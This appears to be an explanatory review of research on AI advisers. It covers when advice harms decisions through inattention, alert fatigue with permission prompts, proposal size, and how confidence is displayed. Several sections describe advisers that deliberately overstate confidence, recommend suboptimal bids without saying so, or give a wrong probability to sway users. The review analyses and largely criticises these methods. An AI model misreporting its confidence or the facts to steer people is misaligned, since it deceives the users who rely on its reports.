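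More data on human choices will probably improve these predictions, but an adviser cannot work out what users want from that data alone. Pirolli objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and this criticism matters in practice for advice. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly how a person behaves, which is what a flawless Centaur would provide. An adviser could use such a model to predict that the smoker will light another cigarette and that the tourist will refuse the distant museum, but still would not know whether either of them would welcome help to do otherwise.

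## Deciding when to advise and what it does to attention

Once an adviser has some idea of what a user wants and tends to miss, it has to decide whether to give advice. Advice takes time to read and changes what the user does next. A doctor who sees a risk score may order an extra test, cancel a planned one or start looking for a different disease. Even accurate advice can lead to a worse decision if it stops the user from finding information the adviser lacked.

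### The price of finding out

In the theory of rational inattention, which Maćkowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt (2023) review in *Rational Inattention*, people choose what to attend to and keep checking as long as another check is worth more than it costs. Many models measure that cost by the uncertainty a check removes, and the standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

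Here p(x) is the probability the user gives to possibility x. Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain and about 0.69 for someone who finds two possibilities equally likely. If removing each unit of entropy costs the user λ (lambda), then

net benefit = decision quality − λ × (entropy before checking − average entropy afterwards)

Decision quality is the average payoff of the final decision, without subtracting the effort of making it. The user maximises net benefit, which does subtract that effort. This is reasonable for someone buying headphones for themselves who would rather read less than find the perfect pair. In medicine, the doctor makes the effort and the patient lives with the decision, so advice can raise the doctor's net benefit while making the patient's treatment worse.

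A rationally inattentive user follows the same bounded choice rule that De Peuter and Kaski used, with κ equal to 1/λ. Here, though, the default q(a) is the share of cases in which the user chooses a, rather than a habit, so it shifts when advice changes what the user believes about a case.

### How a correct alert can stop useful tests

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) use an invented medical example to show how such a user can make worse decisions after receiving correct advice. A doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Thirty per cent are low-risk and benefit slightly from treatment, with a payoff of 1. Sixty per cent have a condition that makes treatment harmful, with a payoff of −3. The remaining 10% are severe cases, and treating them has a payoff of 3. Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0, and λ is 1.

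Treating everyone would give an average payoff of −1.2, so a doctor who could not run tests would treat nobody. With tests available, the doctor does some testing, then treats about 44% of the low-risk patients, 1% of those the treatment would harm and 86% of the severe cases. Decision quality is 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves a net benefit of 0.120.

Now an AI adviser flags every severe case and never raises a false alarm. The doctor treats the flagged patients immediately. Of the others, one third are low-risk and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Sorting them perfectly would gain 1/3 per patient, but it would remove 0.64 units of entropy, at an entropy cost almost twice the gain. Less thorough tests are not worthwhile either. Under entropy costs, the doctor should neither test nor treat anyone in a group if the average of e<sup>u/λ</sup> over the group is below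 1, where u is the payoff from treating a patient. For the unflagged patients, this average is (1/3)e + (2/3)e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.94.

For 1,000 patients, the example works out as follows:

| Patients | Number | Payoff if treated | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
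| **Total payoff** | | | **364** | **300** |

With the advice, the doctor treats 14 additional severe patients and spares 9 others a harmful treatment, but 133 low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. Decision quality falls about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The doctor's net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor no longer spends anything on tests. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown" and show that the loss persists under small changes to the numbers.

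The doctor in this example understands the advice perfectly and has no cognitive biases, so the loss does not come from over-reliance on wrong advice, and training the doctor to interpret the flag would not help. A hospital could discover the problem by recording which tests doctors stop ordering after it introduces the system, but asking doctors whether the system helps them would probably not reveal it.

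When the effort of attention is measured using entropy, advice can never lower the user's net benefit, but this guarantee doesn't hold for every measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues use the same treatment payoffs with a quadratic measure and different probabilities to construct advice that reduces decision quality from 1.113 to 0.863 and net benefit from 0.629 to 0.496. This can happen because, under the quadratic measure, the same test may take more effort after advice changes the user's starting belief.

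### Attention that drifts to routine cases

Advice can also redirect a user's attention. In Chen and colleagues' second example, the user, who could be a triage nurse, sorts cases into four categories. Three are serious, each containing about 13% of cases, and correctly classifying a case in any of them is worth 30. The fourth is routine and contains 62% of cases, and correctly classifying one of these is worth 5. Attention takes a lot of effort in this example (λ = 100), so the nurse learns little about any single case.

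Without advice, the nurse never chooses the routine category and uses their limited attention to tell the serious categories apart. The AI adviser then divides cases into two groups. The probability that a case is routine rises to 70% in the larger group, which contains 80% of all cases, and falls to 30% in the smaller group. For the larger group, the nurse now chooses "routine" 85% of the time and examines the cases less. Decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, while net benefit rises from 4.192 to 4.349.

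The fall is only 0.6%, but the figures imply a large change in who gets the right classification. Advice raises the share of routine cases the nurse classifies correctly from zero to 77%, but lowers the share of serious cases from 40% to 19%. An evaluation that counted correct answers would record a big improvement, since routine cases are so common. Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category, along with how much follow-up each receives.

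### Two possibilities or more

This kind of harm cannot occur when only two states of the world are possible. Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never lowers decision quality in such problems, whatever the available actions and payoffs, for every cost of checking in the family they study. With two states, a belief is a single number, such as the probability that a patient has an infection. Advice can change that number and reduce checking, but there is no second question for it to draw attention away from. In *Human and machine*, Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) had studied a narrower case with two states and two actions. In their model, machine input always improves overall accuracy, but it can make some kinds of error more common. It can also make users work harder when they are already under the most strain from time pressure or multitasking.

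A designer relying on this guarantee has to count states, not actions. The doctor in the treatment example has only two actions, to treat or not, but three states, one for each kind of patient. Classification problems are somewhat safer because, with entropy costs, advice cannot reduce decision quality when every category is equally important or when there are only three categories, which is why the triage example has four.

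Outside these cases, improving the advice may make decisions worse before it makes them better. Suppose the adviser in the treatment example flags severe cases on some days and says nothing on others. As the share of days with flags rises from 0 to 100%, decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the adviser then reveals every patient's exact condition on a growing share of days, quality rises towards 0.600, the most any doctor could achieve. Quality returns to the unaided level only when the adviser does this on about 21% of days. A developer who tested two versions in the range where quality falls would find that the more informative one led to worse decisions.

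Making advice easier to read can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues extend their model so that interpreting the advice also takes effort. In their numerical example, decision quality without advice is 3.712. When interpretation takes no effort, users read the advice fully but do less checking of their own, and quality falls to 3.467. When it takes moderate effort, quality is slightly lower, at 3.452, because users take less from the advice but do not go back to checking for themselves. Once interpretation is hard enough, they ignore the advice and quality returns to 3.712. Making advice hard to read would be a poor remedy, since a system that everyone ignores has no value. But a developer who shortens an explanation should test what users stop looking up as a result.

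### Do people check this way?

These results assume that people check more when checking is worth more. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, tested this in a laboratory with 156 undergraduates in Guatemala and the United States. Participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls had the jar's colour and 40 had the other. Everyone saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could pay for up to five more. Some saw all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

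A participant who has seen all four free balls, three red and one blue, should buy at least three more or none, because one or two more cannot put blue ahead. But if a participant has seen two red balls and expects two more free ones, a single purchased ball could decide which colour ends up ahead. As the theory predicts, participants whose first balls favoured one colour bought more when they expected more free balls. When the first balls were evenly split, expecting more free balls made participants buy less.

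An adviser could use this by telling the user that a second opinion will follow and letting them investigate first. But the theory does not predict that the extra checking will improve decisions in this task, and coloured balls are far simpler than medical records. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people respond to the timing of information as well as the amount.

### How many options to show

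An adviser that does speak has to decide how much to show. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopping assistant whose user makes two kinds of effort. The user first describes what they want, which costs more the more precise the description is. The assistant then shows n products, and the user finds the best of them at a cost of λ<sub>s</sub> ln n, where λ<sub>s</sub> is the price of search. The aim is to choose the precision and n that maximise

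match of the best product shown − cost of describing − λ<sub>s</sub> ln n

Options multiply when the user leaves features open. If a buyer of headphones has not mentioned price, style or size, and each has three plausible levels, covering every combination takes 27 products. Answering one question about price cuts the list to nine. In the model, the best number of products therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, though usually slowly. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features in which the best list has 15 products. (The growth rate they report for it, 0.15 per feature, would give only nine under their own formula.)

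If the assistant draws its suggestions at random from its beliefs about what the user wants, it is often best for the user to give a rough description and for the assistant to list several products. A single recommendation is best when describing what one wants takes little enough effort compared with searching. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, where reading several versions would take too much time and a careful request is worth the effort. Window shoppers, by contrast, can hardly say what they want, so the assistant should ask them for little and show them many products.

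A more sophisticated assistant can choose how closely its suggestions follow the user's description. With such an assistant, when products have many features, the user should no longer mix describing and browsing but either describe their wishes well and receive one product or say nothing and browse, whichever takes less effort per unit of information.

Lists chosen with this model are probably too long for people. The model assumes that users always find the best product on the list, and that search effort grows logarithmically, so going from ten products to twenty is no harder than going from one to two. If effort rose in proportion to the number of products, shorter lists would be better. A user who satisfices, as Simon described, may also stop at the third product and never see the best one. The result about questions is more robust, because asking about a feature that would eliminate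 most of the list saves effort whether effort grows logarithmically or proportionally.

### Withholding information to protect attention

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study an adviser who cares only about the quality of the user's decision, while the user also wants to limit effort. They show that giving full information is guaranteed to be best only when the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information so that the user attends to the rest.

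Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), analyzes this for a teacher and a student. Exam statements are true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and scores 4 minus the squared distance from the correct answer. Attention takes effort, which the model counts as a loss to the student of k times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after learning.

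Suppose the three answers are equally common and k is 1. If the teacher explains everything, the student finds it worthwhile to learn only whether each statement leans true or false. They answer 2/3 or −2/3, putting uncertain statements on either side at random, and score 3.78 on average. If the teacher says only which statements are false, the student learns that distinction fully. They answer −1 for the false statements and 1/2 for the true and uncertain ones, and score 3.83 on average.

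The decision improves here but the user is worse off, which is the reverse of the treatment example. After subtracting effort, the student's net benefit falls from 3.56 to 3.50. The student would have preferred the full explanation, but if a button revealed it, they would go back to skimming and the improvement would be lost.

The best way to withhold information depends on k, the effort attention takes. If the answers are equally common, the teacher should explain everything when k is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.86, the teacher should present some true and false statements as uncertain, which Lipnowski and colleagues call downplaying. Between about 0.86 and 2, the teacher should exaggerate by presenting uncertain statements as true or false. Above 2, the student ignores the teacher.

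The best way to advise changes when the user's effort goes into understanding the adviser's message, rather than into learning about the world from available data. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarises a model of this case that he developed with Ilya Segal. In their model, the adviser should give a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full information when it is not, so that the user saves their attention for the cases where it helps most. An adviser with other interests can instead overwhelm the user with distracting detail.

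Bloedel's version is easier to apply. For example, a doctor's adviser could state plainly that two drugs must not be combined, and set out the evidence only where the choice is close. Downplaying and exaggerating are much riskier. They require the adviser to know fairly precisely how much effort attention takes, which is hard to infer from behaviour. They also assume that the student knows how the adviser groups the statements. A student who didn't know would believe that every uncertain statement was true, so in practice the adviser would be misleading them. An improvement of 0.06 points out of 4 is rarely worth the loss of trust.

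### Alerts that nobody reads

The models so far treat each decision separately, but users of real systems receive one message after another. The best-known case is hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be the right decision, for instance when the doctor is already monitoring the interaction. The rates therefore show that many alerts do not change what doctors do, but not how many of those alerts mattered.

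Many coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of its plans, which outline what it intends to do. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

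Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore included one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in each session of a test with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

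Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But even the early figure of 17% is very low, so repetition explains only part of the problem. Rational inattention could explain the rest. If almost every command is safe, reading each one carefully removes little uncertainty about what to do, and approving without reading saves effort. A plan is different because the user often has a real choice to make.

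### A rule for interrupting

An adviser should count the attention that a message uses now and the attention that later messages will lose because of it. It should interrupt when

a × g > c + f

Here a is the chance that the user attends to the message, and g is the expected improvement in the decision if they do. Because g has to account for any checks the user would stop making, it can be negative even for correct advice, as it was for the flag in the treatment example. The immediate loss from using the user's attention is c. The future loss, f, is the drop in the user's chance of attending to each later message multiplied by the value of attending to it, summed over all later messages.

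Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how large f can be. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell by 12 percentage points over about 50 requests. If the decline was steady and the requests caused it, each request reduced the share by about 0.24 points. Suppose one dangerous command will appear later in the session, and the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair if the command isn't blocked. An extra request now adds 0.0024 × 1,000, or 2.4 minutes, of expected repair work. If dealing with the request takes 0.1 minutes, it adds 2.5 minutes of expected work in total.

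Early in a session, if a user blocks 17% of the dangerous commands the agent asks about, asking about a dangerous command saves an average of 170 minutes. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the command has at least a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. A designer who ignored the effect on later requests would set the threshold at 0.06%, interrupting users for commands 25 times less likely to be dangerous. The exact figures depend on the assumed repair time and on attention declining steadily, but the effect on later requests, f, is much larger than the immediate cost of asking, c, whenever later mistakes take a long time to repair.

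The rule favours asking about a whole plan over asking about each step, because this interrupts the user only once, about something they are likely to have an opinion on. It also favours handling routine risks automatically and saving interruptions for decisions that need the user's knowledge. Automatic checks make mistakes too, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use) themselves.

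An adviser's silence also affects what users do. When users know that an adviser speaks up only about serious problems, they treat silence as reassurance. In the treatment example, the damage occurred among the 900 patients whom the adviser did not flag. Adding a note that some of them might still benefit from treatment would change nothing, because the doctor already knew that. But if testing took the doctor about a fifth less effort, for example because the adviser filled in the order form, the model's formulas imply that decision quality would return to its level without advice.

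## Choosing advice that people can judge and use

An adviser that has decided to speak still has to choose what to recommend. The obvious candidate is the action that would be best for the user. But a user who finds that action implausible may reject it and carry on with a much worse plan, when they would have accepted something almost as good. Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015), in *When Suboptimal Rules*, argued that advisers should therefore sometimes recommend a second-best action on purpose. They start from a simple formula:

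expected gain = P(user accepts) × (value of the advice − value of the user's own plan)

Recommending a slightly worse action can give better results than recommending the best one if users accept it more often. The formula assumes that a user who rejects the advice goes back to their original plan. Elmalech and colleagues call this assumption a bit naive, because even rejected advice can change someone's mind.

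### Two games with implausible answers

In their first game, a participant bids for a company. Its value to the present owner is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The company would be worth x times as much to the buyer, and the owner sells if the bid is above the owner's value. Suppose x is 1.6 and the buyer bids 60. The owner sells only when the company is worth less than 60, so the companies that change hands are worth 30 on average to the owner and 48 to the buyer, who has paid 60. In general, a bid of O earns on average

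(O/100) × (xO/2 − O) = O²(x − 2)/200

When x is below 2, this is negative for every bid above zero, so the buyer should bid nothing, even though the company is worth more to them than to the owner. When x is above 2, they should bid the full 100. Without advice, only 3% of participants made the best bid, and at x = 1.6, 36% of them bid 60 or more.

Elmalech and colleagues assumed that the best bid looks strangest when x is close to 2, where it jumps from 0 to 100, so they moved their advice furthest towards intuition there. For x between 1 and 2, the adviser recommended a bid of 50(x − 1)³, which is about 11 at x = 1.6. By the formula above, that bid loses 0.23 on average, while a bid of 60 loses 7.2. The compromise loses so little that it works better than recommending the best bid if users accept it even 4% more often. For x between 2 and 3, the adviser recommended somewhat less than 100.

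In the second game, players estimated the probability that at least two students in a class share a birthday. It is 57% for 25 students and 86% for 38, which people find hard to believe. The adviser here understated the true probability, and its error was largest at the class sizes where each extra student raises that probability most.

Each game had 50 participants without advice, 50 with the best advice and 50 with the compromise. In the company game, participants given the best advice bid within 10 of the best bid 35% of the time when x was below 2 and 43% of the time when x was above 2. The compromise raised these figures to 40% and 64%. In the birthday game, 28% to 38% of people given the correct probability still answered more than 20 points away from it, depending on class size. Among those given the understated probability, 16% to 32% did.

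Part of the benefit seems to have come from trust. At x = 1 and x = 3, both advisers recommended the same bids, yet participants bid better with the adviser that had offered compromises in other rounds. Elmalech and colleagues suggest that people trusted this adviser because its earlier advice had looked more sensible.

The method works only when the options lie on a scale and their value falls steadily with distance from the best one. It can move a recommended bid halfway towards the user's intuition, for example, but it can't help with a choice such as whether to operate on a patient, which has no halfway point. Participants in the company game also saw their results only at the end, so they couldn't use them to find out what the adviser was doing during the game.

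### Repeated advice

Levy and Sarne (2016), in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, removed that protection. They had 500 people play 25 rounds of nearly the same game, with cars worth up to $1,000. In each round, participants with an adviser entered a bid, saw the adviser's bid, chose one of the two, and then learned what each would have earned. The 2015 adviser produced the lowest profits of the four advisers tested, which included one that always recommended the best bid.

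The most profitable adviser began with compromises, recommending bids that people often choose by themselves, $300 when x was below 2 and $700 when it was above. Each later recommendation was $30 closer to the best bid, which the adviser reached after about ten rounds of each type. Participants with this adviser earned 55% to 71% more than those in the other groups. They accepted 38% of its recommendations, compared with 25% for the adviser that recommended the best bid from the start. Even in the last few rounds, when the two advisers gave identical advice, participants accepted it more often from the one that had begun with compromises.

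Users did not learn why the advice was right. The bids they entered before seeing it were no better in the last six rounds than in the first six, with any adviser. A user who lost access to the gradual adviser would presumably go back to losing money. Users also trusted that adviser partly because it agreed with them at first, and an adviser that gave bad recommendations could earn trust the same way.

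Participants earned less with the 2015 adviser than with the one that always gave the best bid, but they rated the 2015 adviser more highly. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would have picked the less profitable one.

### Changes small enough to check

Users can also turn down good advice because judging it takes too much work. A programmer may refuse a rewrite of an entire program that would improve it, because reading the new code would take all day, but accept a ten-line repair. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build this into a model of how users respond to proposals:

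P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. ΔV is how much the user would gain by their own standards, and d is the size of the proposed change. g converts that size into the burden of judging it, and ρ (rho) is how much that burden matters to this user. As before, κ sets how sharply the user responds to the difference. The formula is the bounded choice rule for two options, accepting and rejecting, with a default that leans further towards rejection as the change gets bigger.

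Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and ΔV = d, so that a change twice as large brings twice the gain but is four times as hard to judge:

| Size of change (d) | Gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average gain | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

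An adviser would get the most acceptances by always proposing changes of size 1. Changes of size 2 produce about 60% more benefit on average, even though users reject half of them. An adviser that ignored how hard changes are to judge would propose changes of size 4 or more and achieve almost nothing.

### What a rejection can teach

The last column of the table shows how much information a single response gives about ρ, measured by Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive an observation is to an unknown quantity. Here it equals κ²g(d)²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the user accepts. Responses give little information when the change is very small, because everyone can judge it easily, or when it is huge, because everyone rejects it. Information peaks just above d = 3, where the user accepts only about 18% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general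 conditions, the most informative proposal is always one that the user will probably reject.

Suppose an adviser assigns equal probability to a user's ρ being 0.3 or 0.7. If it proposes a change of size 1, a user with the lower value accepts 67% of the time and one with the higher value 57%, so either response leaves the adviser almost as uncertain as before. At size 3, the acceptance rates are 57% and 4%. An acceptance then makes the lower value 16 times as likely as the higher one, and a rejection makes the higher value about 2.3 times as likely as the lower one. After a rejection, the adviser has reason to break its next proposal into smaller pieces.

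This calculation treats the user's preferences as known, but a programmer may reject a rewrite either because it is a bad idea or because it is too long to read. Offering one small part of the rewrite would help distinguish these reasons, as suggesting the museum around the corner did with the tourist.

Zhu and colleagues tested the approach only in simulations. In the main one, a user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches on a map, and the adviser could make five proposals to work out which branch it was and get the user there. When changes were hard to judge (ρ = 0.30), a planner that took this difficulty into account and looked two proposals ahead succeeded 51.5% of the time. The best planner that looked only one proposal ahead succeeded 21.5% of the time, and one that ignored the difficulty never succeeded. At ρ = 0.18, the two-step planner did no better than the one-step planners.

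The case for making proposals in order to learn from them is weaker. A simpler two-step planner, which learned from real responses but did not plan with future learning in mind, did better than the full version on the same task, with 76.5%. The full version did better on a second task, by 81.5% to 55.5%, but Zhu and colleagues had designed that task so that an early probe would help. In both tests, the simulated users followed the formula that the planner assumed, and a rejected proposal only used up a turn, whereas real users may lose patience. *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Gal and colleagues) studied people who received repeated advice on tasks such as choosing a route to work, and found that advice that turned out badly made them less likely to follow later advice.

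Zhu and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting steps on a map, but they acknowledge that the right measure depends on the task. Changing one digit in a prescription is a tiny edit, but it can be harder to judge than rewording the whole page of instructions.

### Overstating an adviser's confidence

A designer can also keep the recommendation the same but change how confident the adviser appears. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, starting with advice that was roughly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Participants answered two-choice questions by placing a marker on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The four tasks were naming the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online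 comments and guessing a person's income level from census data. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected responses from 49 to 79 people per task and trained two small neural networks on them. One predicted whether a person would change their answer after seeing the advice, and the other predicted by how much. They then searched for the display of confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate, using the formula

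displayed confidence = σ(α|A| + β)

where A is the logarithm of the odds that the adviser gives its answer. With α = 1 and β = 0 the display is honest. With α = 1 and β = 1, the adviser displays 80% when its real confidence is 60%, and 96% when it is 90%. The recommended answer never changes. The search settled on a large β, so even the adviser's least certain answers looked fairly confident.

In the main experiment, which had 50 new American participants for each task, the overstated display improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did two of the tasks, and the display raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant when Vodrahalli and colleagues combined the results from both countries.

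Much of this is explained by the adviser being better than the participants at every task. On paintings, the adviser was right 90% of the time and unaided participants 64%. If their errors were independent, the adviser would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people defer to it more often would improve their accuracy. On sarcasm, the adviser was right 78% of the time and unaided participants 73%, so under the same assumption it would be right in only 57% of disagreements. The gains were indeed larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate.

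### Later evidence on overconfident advice

The result reversed with a weaker adviser. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) also asked people to recognise cities in photographs, this time with three possible answers and an adviser that was right 70% of the time. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the adviser's average stated confidence was 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it was 80%. With the overconfident adviser, people followed wrong advice 41% of the time instead of 28%, and only 26% of them noticed a problem. When stated confidence was too low, at 60%, accuracy rose by only 6.5 points because people ignored more of the correct advice.

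Any benefit may also fade as users gain experience. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials in which they used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was correct, then found out if it was. People with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, by which point they did as well as people whose AI was not overconfident. Learning was easy in this setting because the AI's confidence differed clearly between right and wrong answers and feedback was immediate. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never find out. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so they could not learn to discount the display.

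*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays, which made some participants' self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. If an AI overstates its confidence, users may carry the resulting overconfidence into decisions they make without it.

Recent theory accepts the finding that calibrated confidence is not always the most useful, but draws a different lesson from it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that users often know things the AI does not. For example, a doctor can see that a patient looks ill, while the adviser has only the test results. The adviser's 70% confidence may then be correct on average across all patients but wrong for those who worry the doctor. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes fitting the AI's confidence to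 the user's own, so that the user can sensibly trust the advice more whenever the number is higher. With ordinary confidence values, even a rational user may sometimes need to trust the advice less when the number is higher, and is unlikely to discover this. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment of this kind can help users learn more efficiently how best to use the advice. This approach could bring some of the benefit without misreporting anything, if the displayed number still matches how often the adviser is right in similar cases.

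### Could the adviser explain what it is doing?

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their adviser can mislead users, and state that the method is not suitable for practical use. The methods in this section differ in how honest they are. If a buyer plans to bid 60 when x is 1.6, an adviser could truthfully say that a bid of 30 would cut the average loss from 7.2 to 1.8. This would move the buyer part of the way towards the best bid, which is 0. The adviser could also say that the best bid is 0, but that a buyer who is determined to bid should offer no more than 10, which loses at most 0.2 on average. The 2015 adviser recommended about 11 and did not mention that 0 was better.

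Levy and Sarne's adviser introduced every recommendation with the words "The best advice I can give you is". This was arguably true if good advice is whatever leads to the best decision. But a user would naturally take it to mean that the adviser knew of no better bid, which was false until the final rounds. The birthday adviser can't be defended in the same way, because it gave a wrong answer to a maths question.

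Leaving out detail can help a user choose without making them believe anything false. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user choosing between two options for a computer command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells the user which option is better, and the full manual also tells them by how much. Under the bounded choice rule with κ = 1 and no default preference, a user who reads the summary expects the better option to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual is careless when only 1 is at stake and picks correctly 73% of the time in those cases. Their overall average is 3.86, slightly lower than with the summary.

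Emmons and colleagues also show that users who know an adviser's policy can still form accurate beliefs when it withholds information. If users know that a list leaves out all incompatible software, they can infer that everything on it is compatible. This suggests a practical test of honesty, which is whether a method would still work if the designer told users about it. An adviser can openly say that it proposes changes small enough to check, or that it has summarised a manual. Overstated confidence fails the test, because users who know that the adviser says 80% when it means 60% will read 80% as 60%.

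Users who learn that an adviser is overconfident may come to trust it too little. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the adviser's confidence was too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. Of those with the overconfident adviser, 74% now recognised the problem, and the group followed wrong advice less often. But the group also trusted the adviser's answers less and rejected more of the correct ones, so its final results did not significantly improve.

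Overstating an AI's confidence might give people a more accurate belief if they hear "70%" and act as though it meant 55%. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the adjusted number to a nudge for users who may not fully absorb what 0.7 means. But they chose the display that led to the best final answers, without checking whether it gave users accurate beliefs about the adviser. Li and Steyvers estimate that their participants began with the opposite error, treating an AI that reported 50% confidence as about 65% accurate. Overstatement makes this error worse.

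A false number can also harm a decision the designer did not consider. Suppose a wrong diagnosis does a patient 10 units of harm, and a second test that catches every error does 2. The test is worth doing whenever the chance of error is above 20%. If the adviser's real confidence is 70%, the test reduces expected harm from 3 units to 2. But a patient who is shown 90% will reasonably skip it. A smaller true step avoids this problem because it leaves the user with correct information for the next choice.

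### Users unlike the average

Vodrahalli and colleagues applied the same adjustment to everyone. The adjustment can help a typical participant who gives too little weight to good advice, but it leads someone who already accepts too much advice to accept even more. It would also hurt an art historian who recognises 95% of the paintings, because the historian would be right in most disagreements with an adviser that is right 90% of the time.

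Users also differ in whether an AI's stated accuracy affects their willingness to accept its advice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who were confident in their own judgement accepted AI recommendations 30% of the time when the stated accuracy was 80%, and 16% when it was lower. For people with little confidence in themselves, the stated accuracy made no significant difference. Overstating the accuracy could therefore sway mainly the users who had their own reasons to disagree.

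Compromise advice has a similar drawback. In the birthday game, between 22% and 42% of participants adopted the correct probability when the adviser gave it. The adviser that understated the probability would have given these people a wrong answer unnecessarily. Elmalech and colleagues planned to build advisers that learn from a few interactions whether someone will accept the best advice. An adviser could start with the best option and offer a smaller step only after a rejection, but Levy and Sarne's results suggest that implausible advice at the start makes people less willing to listen later. Offering both options at once takes more of the user's attention, but removes the need to predict whether the user will accept the best one.

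## Presenting risks, options and uncertainty

The same advice can lead to different decisions depending on its wording, number format and layout, because users may find one version easier to understand or notice different facts in each. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the content fixed and varying only its form.

### Counts instead of percentages

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with a positive result is ill is

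(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite an earlier study of how physicians answered a version of this problem about breast cancer. Of 100 physicians, 95 estimated the probability at between 70% and 80%.

The answer is much easier to find from a count of 1,000 people:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
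|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| **Total** | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 people who test positive, 8 are ill, which is again about 8%. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies because someone who met 1,000 people one after another and kept a tally would end up with them. A user needs only two numbers to find the answer: the 8 ill people who test positive and the 95 healthy people who do. The user doesn't have to consider the base rate separately, because both numbers already include it. There are so many healthy people that even a low error rate produces 95 false alarms.

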